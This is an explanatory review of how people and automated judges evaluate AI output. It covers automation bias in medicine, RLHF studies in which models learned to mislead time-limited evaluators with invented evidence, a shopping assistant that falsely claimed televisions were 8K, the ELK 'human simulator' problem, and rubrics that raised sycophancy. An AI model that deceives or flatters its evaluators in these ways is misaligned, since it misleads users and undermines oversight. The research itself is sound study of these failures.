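*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. They did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done without any suggestions.

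Training people to question AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 28 points.

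### When seeing the AI's answer helps

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start and scored 85 percent. The other scored 75 percent with ordinary resources and 82 percent after consulting the AI. Chance could explain the 3-point difference between these final scores, but the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Except for the final diagnosis, the scores depended on the opinions of physicians who didn't know which group had written the answers they graded.

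The AI alone scored 87 percent, so most of these physicians stood to gain from it. People who know less than the AI should gain the most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Seeing an AI's answer can make evaluators more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions and an independent evaluator is right on 80 percent. Suppose also that seeing the AI's answer raises the evaluator's accuracy to 95 percent where the AI is right and lowers it to 40 percent where the AI is wrong. The evaluator's overall accuracy rises from 80 to 89.5 percent, but they now catch only 4 of the AI's 10 errors instead of 8.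 Their approval now multiplies the odds that the AI is right by about 1.6, down from 4.

A developer who wants to know how often a diagnostic AI is wrong should not show its answers to the doctors evaluating it, although a hospital may reasonably show them to a doctor who is trying to reach the best diagnosis for a patient.

The evaluator's answer can also influence the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's view, but in 48 percent of a sample of 29 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent of matched cases in which it hadn't seen them. A developer who wants two independent answers has to keep the evaluator and the AI from seeing each other's answer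 before giving their own, because telling the AI to work independently isn't enough.

### What each remedy costs

Judging before seeing the AI's answer may take longer. Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group spent about a minute more on each case, although chance could explain the difference. Six of the group's 43 members also didn't always follow the procedure. According to the essay on grading AI output, evaluators who work alone struggle to give a long answer a single score against a complex set of criteria, and they may lose interest.

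For long answers, evaluators could instead list what a good answer must contain before they read the AI's. For a contract summary, the list might include the price, the end date and the penalty for leaving early. The essay proposes a similar method, in which experts decide which facts matter and a language model finds them in the answers. The first list may be incomplete, since people often discover new criteria as they grade. Evaluators can add these if they mark them as added after seeing the AI's answer.

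It can be hard to hide the AI's verdict from evaluators. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system in which radiologists could choose whether to use AI support for each examination, but their list of examinations already showed the AI's initial verdict. Some radiologists used the AI-supported software to read the examinations marked "normal", then switched to other software for the rest. A developer therefore needs to remove the AI's verdict from file names, sorting and color codes, as well as from the page where evaluators give their judgment.

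Evaluators can also see the answer without being told that it came from an AI. This doesn't make their judgments independent, and it may make them less careful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The researchers knew from biopsies and two years of follow-up which women had cancer. When the radiologists knew who or what had made the marks, they corrected an error in 19.1 percent of cases, compared with 13.6 percent when the source was hidden. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague. The AI's manufacturer was among the authors' affiliations, but the results didn't favor its product, which raised more false alarms than the human readers.

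Hiding the source is more useful when evaluators compare an AI's work with a person's, because they may otherwise favor one because of who produced it. When they are looking for errors in an AI's answer, telling them where it came from is usually better. A warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings reduced the AI's influence, though the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. But the physicians in Pakistan had received much more than a warning and still did worse when given bad advice.

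Having a second person answer each item without seeing the AI's answer gives the clearest comparison but doubles the work. A developer can limit the extra work by using these blind judges on only a random sample. Suppose evaluators who see the AI's answers approve 90 percent of them, while blind judges reach the same answer on only 74 percent. The 16-point gap shows how much seeing the answer changes people's judgments. If the sample includes some items with known answers, the developer can also check whether seeing the AI's answer makes those judgments more accurate.

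When independent judgments disagree with the AI, someone has to find out who is right. In the example with accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, the evaluator and the AI disagree on 26 of 100 questions, including 8 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. A third person can check those 26 without rechecking the other 74. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee examines any conflict.

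### When there is no time to check

An evaluator who judges independently may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that including the AI's explanation doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

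In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on the approval of people who can't check its answers properly. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In another, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct answers to the questions and had a full set of tests for the programs.

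Two reward models were tried for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was based on two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
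|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than tossing a coin. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. After training, the model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people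 far less often.

### How far to trust that result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported that the training software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The AI therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

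Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which supports their explanation. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the missing text can't have been the only cause of that pattern. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't ask people to evaluate the new answers.

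In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that many companies also have to shorten text during training. Wen's team deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critique is a good reason not to treat these error rates as typical of RLHF. But the evaluators did approve more wrong answers, and the dispute helps explain why. If the reward can't depend on what the passage says, the model can learn to be persuasive, whereas a reward that can depend on it may teach the model to read the passage. Developers who collect quick approvals of long answers are closer to the first case.

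In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. When training rewarded customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but purchases got worse. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. Another language model played the customers during training, so the result doesn't show how often real customers would reward such claims.

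### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general form of the problem. In its example, an AI operates a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that video, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, but people who see only the video can't detect it.

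The obvious solution is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers that people supply for simple cases they fully understand. The AI may learn to report what it has worked out about the vault, as intended, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the video. Christiano and colleagues call the first a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator".

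In simple cases, people believe the truth, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and earn the same score. But if the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator would say the diamond is gone, and the human simulator would say it is still there. An evaluator who trusts the video would approve of the human simulator's answer.

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and are fooled in 10 of them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990, so training favors the simulator. If the developer finds and removes the 10 mistakes, the two methods tie, and the score doesn't show which one the AI has learned. The AI can learn the simulator without any intention to deceive, because training rewards predicting people's answers.

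One reason for optimism is that an AI that already tracks the diamond may find it easier to report its location than to simulate a person watching a video. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible but want a method that doesn't depend on it. One proposal was to reward answers that vary more with the AI's internal state, since a simulator that never notices hidden tampering would keep giving the same answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a simulator could vary its answers without making them more truthful, by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities that a person watching the video would consider.

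Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers from the internal activity of a model trained with RLHF, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues tested one method on one small model, but their result shows that success in detecting deliberately planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise unintentionally in training.

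The problem is easier if the developer has evidence besides the evaluator's belief. If someone opens the vault in a random sample of cases, including some with tampering, the direct translator will match the results more often than the simulator. Even then, an AI could learn to predict what a person who opened the vault would believe, and it would give the wrong answer if a thief had left a convincing fake.

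### Making answers easier to check

Liang and colleagues used this kind of evidence for the shopping assistant. Before the evaluator rated a conversation, a language model simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television wasn't 8K. Satisfaction and purchase quality then rose together. The simulation can be wrong, but the assistant can't improve its rating by giving a false impression of the product, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on that impression. Purchases and satisfaction also improved in their study with real users.

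Some answers can be divided into parts that are quick to check. An evaluator can compare the price, end date and penalty in a contract summary with the relevant clauses instead of judging the summary as a whole. A confident tone elsewhere in the summary then has less influence. But if the AI chooses the parts, every sentence may be correct while the summary leaves out the penalty. A list of parts written in advance helps to catch such omissions. Checking parts separately can also miss errors in how they fit together, as when every step of a plan is sensible but two of them can't happen on the same day.

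Another approach is to have a second AI criticize the answer. An evaluator with three minutes can't read a long passage carefully, but can check one sentence that the critic quotes as contradicting the answer. Finding no problems is much weaker evidence than a confirmed objection, because the critic may share the first AI's mistakes. The critic's objections can also mislead, so evaluators should count only those they can confirm.

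Everett and colleagues' system criticized both its own diagnosis and the physician's. An earlier trial that used the same cases and an ordinary chatbot had found no significant improvement in physicians' scores. The criticism may explain the better result, but the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with AI, and neither trial tested criticism separately. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on subtle errors. A fair test would give evaluators the same subtle errors with and without a critic, and would include correct answers to check whether the critic makes evaluators reject those more often.

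Evaluators also need a way to say that they couldn't check an answer. Wen and colleagues let their programming evaluators report 50 percent confidence, but deliberately set the payments to discourage it. Access to AI advice may also make evaluators less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could ask an AI almost never withheld an answer. A developer can make "couldn't check" a separate option, pay the same for it as for any other careful judgment, and report how often evaluators choose it. If evaluators approve 70 answers, reject 10 and can't check 20, the approval rate is 70 percent, and the 20 unchecked answers need more time or a different kind of evidence.

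## How to validate an automated judge

People rarely have time to grade every answer an AI produces, so developers often use an automated judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. They usually test the judge first by having it label the same sample of outputs as people do. They accept the judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical example. Five experts checked its judges' labels on three questions, including whether a model had memorized a law. On that question, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.77 between the judge and the experts' combined label, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. The other two questions gave similar results, and the paper concludes that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale".

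### Matching people who often disagree

The procedure's results are harder to interpret when people disagree more. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with replies such as "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 responses. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled whether each response maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim. One expert labeled 320 responses, and a second labeled 100 of those. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts.

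The judge passes by the usual standard. The result suggests that it could replace a second expert without making the labels much less consistent, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. The experts chose different labels for 31 of the 100 responses, and at most one of them can be right each time. Their average accuracy therefore can't be above 84.5 percent, even if they were right whenever they agreed.

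Similar kappas also don't mean that the judge and the experts had trouble with the same responses. On the 69 responses where the experts agreed, the judge gave their label only 31 times (44.9 percent). Even if it gave the first expert's label on all 31 disputed responses, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of these 100, compared with 70.9 percent of the full 320. So it did worse on this subset than on the rest, which the overall kappa doesn't show.

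Most of the disagreement was over fine distinctions, such as whether a model had maintained its claim or modified it. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four labels into two, claim kept and claim dropped, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2 percent of the time. The finding that models dropped their claim in about 17 percent of responses is therefore better supported than the split between the 65 percent in which they maintained it and the 18 percent in which they modified it.

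Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 100 responses, the experts' kappa of 0.54 has a margin of error of about 0.13. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.40 with the first expert, which is much lower but only just outside that margin.

The standard also gets easier to meet as the human labels get worse. If people chose their labels by flipping a coin, a judge that did the same would agree with them as often as they agree with one another.

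Stable scores across repeated runs don't show that a judge is accurate, though developers sometimes take them as a sign of quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges by having each score 300 answers three times. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and the other for 92.3 percent. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. The more consistent judge's scores were on average 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Both models are far weaker than current judges, but a stronger judge can also repeat the same mistake every time.

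### Statistical tests for replacing a person

Researchers have proposed tests to make precise the claim that a model judges about as well as a person. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out each human annotator in turn and compare both that person and the model with the remaining annotators. The model passes if, after a small allowance for its lower cost, it does at least as well as the person left out in at least half of these comparisons. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

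This test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. A model passes if the results show with 95 percent confidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10 percent.

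Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in only 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Judges also failed on tasks where people agree. People agreed most on a dataset about loneliness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), but no judge passed there, and the best one reduced alpha to 0.61.

One dataset contained photographs with known labels, so the researchers could compare the test's results with accuracy. People were right 94 percent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, but it can't show what happens when most people are wrong about an item.

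The test by Calderon and colleagues assumes that no true answers are available and uses the annotators' answers instead, so their claim that after it "researchers can confidently rely on the LLM's annotations" goes too far. Omar and colleagues are more careful, saying that their test evaluates whether a model can replace a person, not whether the labels contain a useful signal. They add that a bias shared by people and the model limits any test based on human labels. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs did not reach that level.

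### One judge and two panels

A judge can also pass or fail depending on whose ratings the developer compares it with. Narayanan showed this using SummEval, which has separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers for 1,600 summaries. The summaries came from 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 articles. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models rate every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, then compared their scores with each panel's average. The table gives the correlations for the largest model (32 billion parameters) and for a single human rater compared with the rest of the same panel.

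| Quality | Judge and experts | One expert and the others | Judge and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.722 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
| Factual consistency | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.025 | 0.628 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.794 | 0.028 | 0.618 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.073 | 0.613 |
| Average | 0.550 | 0.761 | 0.039 | 0.622 |

On relevance, the judge agreed with the experts' average rating as well as one expert agreed with the average of the other two. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than an average of two. A developer could have accepted the judge for relevance using only the experts' ratings, but would have rejected it on every quality using only the crowdworkers' ratings.

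Narayanan tested several explanations for the difference:

- **Noise.** On coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts, where 1 means no random error. Correcting the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers for noise would raise it only from 0.030 to 0.033.
- **A weak judge.** Increasing the judge's size 64-fold raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts didn't predict the crowdworkers' ratings any better than the judge did.
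- **A halo effect.** Crowdworkers may give a summary similar scores on every quality because of a general impression. If so, their overall scores should still have followed the experts' overall scores, but the correlation was only 0.07.
- **Length.** The crowdworkers' ratings had almost no correlation with the length of a summary.

The most useful test is whether the ratings distinguish the systems the benchmark is meant to compare. Differences between systems explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they were rating. They explained 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, about the 0.9 percent expected by chance. Differences between articles explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have responded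 to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, perhaps its subject.

A developer can run this test without collecting new labels. Passing it isn't enough to validate a judge, because a panel that preferred longer summaries would also distinguish the systems. The largest judge distinguished them more sharply than the experts did, partly because of length. The test matters less if the developer wants to find individual bad summaries rather than rank systems.

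Narayanan points to a precedent in machine translation. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in translations that crowdworkers had already scored. The two groups ranked the translation systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowdworkers did.

The summary result comes from one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. It also doesn't show why the panels differed. Only the experts had a second round, so the difference may come from the procedure as well as from expertise. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work in general. Repeating the study would be difficult. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges, and only SummEval had the separate ratings needed to compare panels on individual items. A developer who merges everyone's ratings into one score can't see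 whether the panels differ.

### Checking the human labels first

Items with known answers can show whether a panel is measuring the right thing. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) used this check on two people who scored whether pairs of entries referred to the same thing. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.90). They also gave true matches an average score of 9.8 and false matches about 1.9, so their scores were a sound standard for the judges.

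Even good human labels may measure something other than what the developer cares about. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated models' reasoning about human-rights cases, and the models also predicted the court's decisions. The automated judges' scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average rating. But even a judge that matched the people perfectly would have been a poor guide to which predictions were right, because the quality of the reasoning was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the prediction. To check the predictions, a developer should compare them with the court's decisions.

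### When the grading rules reward agreement

Automated judges normally follow a rubric, a set of written grading rules. If the rubric rewards the wrong behavior, even a judge that applies it perfectly will reward that behavior.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in a training experiment. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from about 3,600 seen in real conversations with an AI. The 20 seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic responses. Claude Opus turned them into grading rules without being told anything about sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also had rules that favored the opposite of each value.

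They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to produce responses that a judge scored highly under each set of rules. After 1,000 training steps, they tested the copies on about 3,300 messages and measured inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needed correction.

| Grading rules | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stressed the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
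| Suppressed the value | 36.93% |

Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. The increase appeared for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The gap also grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250.

The experiment shows that ordinary-sounding rules can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often they do. The researchers chose these values because they expected an effect, and 20 values chosen at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment also trained only one small model. About two-thirds of the 2.95 points came from stressing the values rather than suppressing them.

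The usual validation could easily miss this problem. If people had applied the supportiveness rules to the same responses, they too would have rewarded responses for validating the user, and the judge would have agreed with them. A developer can catch the problem by adding to the validation sample some responses that politely correct a false claim, then checking whether the rules give them a high score.

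### Is it circular to validate a sycophancy grader with people?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used another automated judge to measure inappropriate agreement and validated it against human labels. Three of the researchers labeled 299 responses, and the judge matched their majority on 275 of them, or 92 percent. On a separate set of 99 responses labeled by five experts, the match rate was 92.9 percent.

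Human labels can help check a grader for sycophancy even if people tend to favor responses that agree with the user. Labeling sycophancy means investigating a question rather than reporting which of two responses one prefers. As in the audit of preference labels, the labeler can look up whether the user's claim is true and then check whether the response endorsed it. The labeler may enjoy the response and still mark it as inappropriate.

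Under the study's definitions, a claim is "invalid" only if evidence refutes it. As long as labelers follow these definitions, their agreement with the grader is evidence that the grader can detect endorsements of false claims. If they relied on their own beliefs instead, the check could become circular, because labelers and a grader with the same misconception would still agree.

For claims that nobody can look up, the label depends more on the labeler's judgment. The three researchers also discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so we can't tell from the study how well they agreed independently. The grader did better where their final labels were unanimous (93 percent) than where they were split (79 percent).

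In all 24 cases where the grader disagreed with most of the researchers, it marked a response as inappropriate agreement and they didn't, so it put the rate at 52 percent instead of 44. This error matters less when comparing two groups if it affects both equally. But the grader wrongly flagged about 14 percent of the responses that the researchers considered acceptable, and if a supportive tone made such mistakes more likely, they could account for some of the 2.95-point difference in the training experiment. People could settle this by labeling a sample of responses from both groups without knowing which rules had produced them.

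### When judges share errors

Developers often add a second judge, or a whole panel of them, in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often this fails. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

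p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8 percent, so the second model misses almost half of the first one's errors. Using a less similar second model, with a correlation of 0.26, only lowers it to 8.2 percent. Halving both models' error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 percent.

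Fifteen open models showed much the same pattern. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. When the researchers used the models' own answers instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That share would be lower if fewer of the claims tested were false.

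Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

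Such matches distort scores when a judge's answers serve as the answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer is wrong. In the same study, judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

A panel of judges may not help much, since the nine that Kohli tested were worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Removing any one of six of the judges improved the panel's accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Weighting each vote by the judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by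 only 0.2 points.

At least one model in a panel may be right even when the majority vote is wrong. For 98.4 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the majority vote was right on far fewer. But a developer without an answer key can't tell which model to believe when the majority is wrong.

Replacing the judge with another model is a limited check. *EUDAIMONIA* ranked 26 models by how often they broke rules against behavior such as flattery. The ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. This makes it unlikely that the order was due to one judge's bias toward its own company's models, but all three judges could still have missed the same violations.

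Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. A developer asks two judges about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Only one can be true, so if both judges accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one judge rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and look the same as a correct pair. Judges that rarely contradict themselves can therefore do well on this check and still share many errors, which a developer can only find with questions whose answers are known.

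## What user trust and satisfaction show about accuracy

Users grade AI systems too, and they far outnumber raters and experts. But they usually don't know the answer to the question they ask a chatbot, so they judge the reply by what they believe, how sure they are and how the conversation feels. Their trust is better evidence of accuracy if they later find out whether the reply was right.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

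Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people judge advisers on a task with definite answers. Two boxes of dots appeared for 0.16 seconds, and 46 participants said which had more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 percent of the time. After each answer, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could then revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half got no feedback on individual answers.

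The advisers erred independently of the participants, so the formula that links agreement to accuracy predicts that someone who is right 70 percent of the time should agree with the better advisers on 62 percent of trials and with the worse ones on 54 percent. People seem to have picked up on this small difference. The better advisers had more influence than the worse ones on participants without feedback, whose results didn't differ reliably from those of participants with feedback. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but with only 23 people in the group without feedback, chance could explain the differences in that group's ratings.

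Pescetelli and Yeung think people judge an adviser partly by their own confidence. If you are 95 percent sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. If you are only 55 percent sure, the disagreement is much weaker evidence of that. Giving more weight to confident judgments lets people discover that an adviser is better than they are, which they could never do if they treated every disagreement as the adviser's mistake. A chatbot user who starts with questions about their own job is doing something similar, and it's a sensible test if they know the job well.

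In a second experiment with another 46 people, the researchers made the advisers' errors depend on the participants' errors. The table shows how they designed the four advisers. The last column, calculated from the design, gives the chance that a participant's first answer was right when the adviser agreed with it. Before any advice, the chance was 70 percent.

| Adviser's accuracy | Overall agreement | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Participant right, given agreement |
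|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% | 92% |
| 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% | 75% |

The adviser in the third row shared so many of the participants' mistakes that its agreement was a slight reason to doubt an answer. Yet participants without feedback trusted the two advisers who often agreed with them more than the others, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on how participants rated them. Accurate advisers did have somewhat more influence on participants' decisions, but this effect was only at the edge of statistical significance.

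Feedback made participants trust the accurate advisers more, but they still preferred advisers who agreed with them, so they favored the less useful of the two accurate ones. Out of every three mistakes a participant made, the favored adviser disputed 1.5 on average, and the other accurate adviser disputed 2.5.

People who read the same news or share the same biases can easily end up with advisers like the one in the third row. In simulations of larger groups, Pescetelli and Yeung found that judging others in this way can produce lasting clusters of people with the same biases.

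### A model that matches people's confident answers

People's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when they are sure of wrong answers. Lu and Yin (2021) created this situation in an experiment with 301 people, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

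Lu and Yin chose 20 initial cases on which people in a pilot study had been confident and mostly agreed with one another. The majority had been right on 14 of them and wrong on 6. The researchers set the model's predictions to match the majority on 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases, depending on the group, and kept its accuracy at 70 percent in all three. Participants never learned which predictions were right. All three groups then saw the same model predictions on ten harder cases.

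People who had seen the model match the majority every time relied on it more in the harder cases than people who had seen it match 40 percent of the time. They were more likely to switch to its answer when it contradicted them, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also considered it more accurate, competent and reliable, although all three models had made the same number of mistakes.

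The model that users trusted least would have been the most useful check on the majority's answers. It was right on all 6 cases that the majority got wrong, and on the 8 cases where it agreed with the majority, both were right. The model that always matched the majority repeated all 6 mistakes, so its agreement was no evidence that the majority was right. Lu and Yin arranged these predictions artificially, and real models will rarely differ so neatly, but a developer who chose among the three by user trust would have passed over the most useful one.

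In a second experiment, 466 people used models that matched the majority on 50 or 80 percent of the first 20 cases and were right on 50 or 80 percent of them. This time, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy before the harder cases. Accuracy then affected how much people relied on the model, and earlier agreement had no detectable effect, though people still thought the 80-percent-accurate model was more competent if it had agreed with them more.

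Lu and Yin suggest that people may have started to doubt themselves when they learned that a model that had often disagreed with them was right 80 percent of the time. That doubt would have been reasonable, because on yes/no questions, someone who agrees half the time with a model that is 80 percent accurate can be right at most 70 percent of the time.

Showing users an accuracy figure therefore helps, but they may apply it too broadly. All the groups in this experiment saw the same predictions for the harder cases, yet people relied on those predictions more when the model was described as 80 percent accurate than when it was described as 50 percent accurate. Similarly, publishing a chatbot's score on exam questions may raise users' trust in its advice about their marriage.

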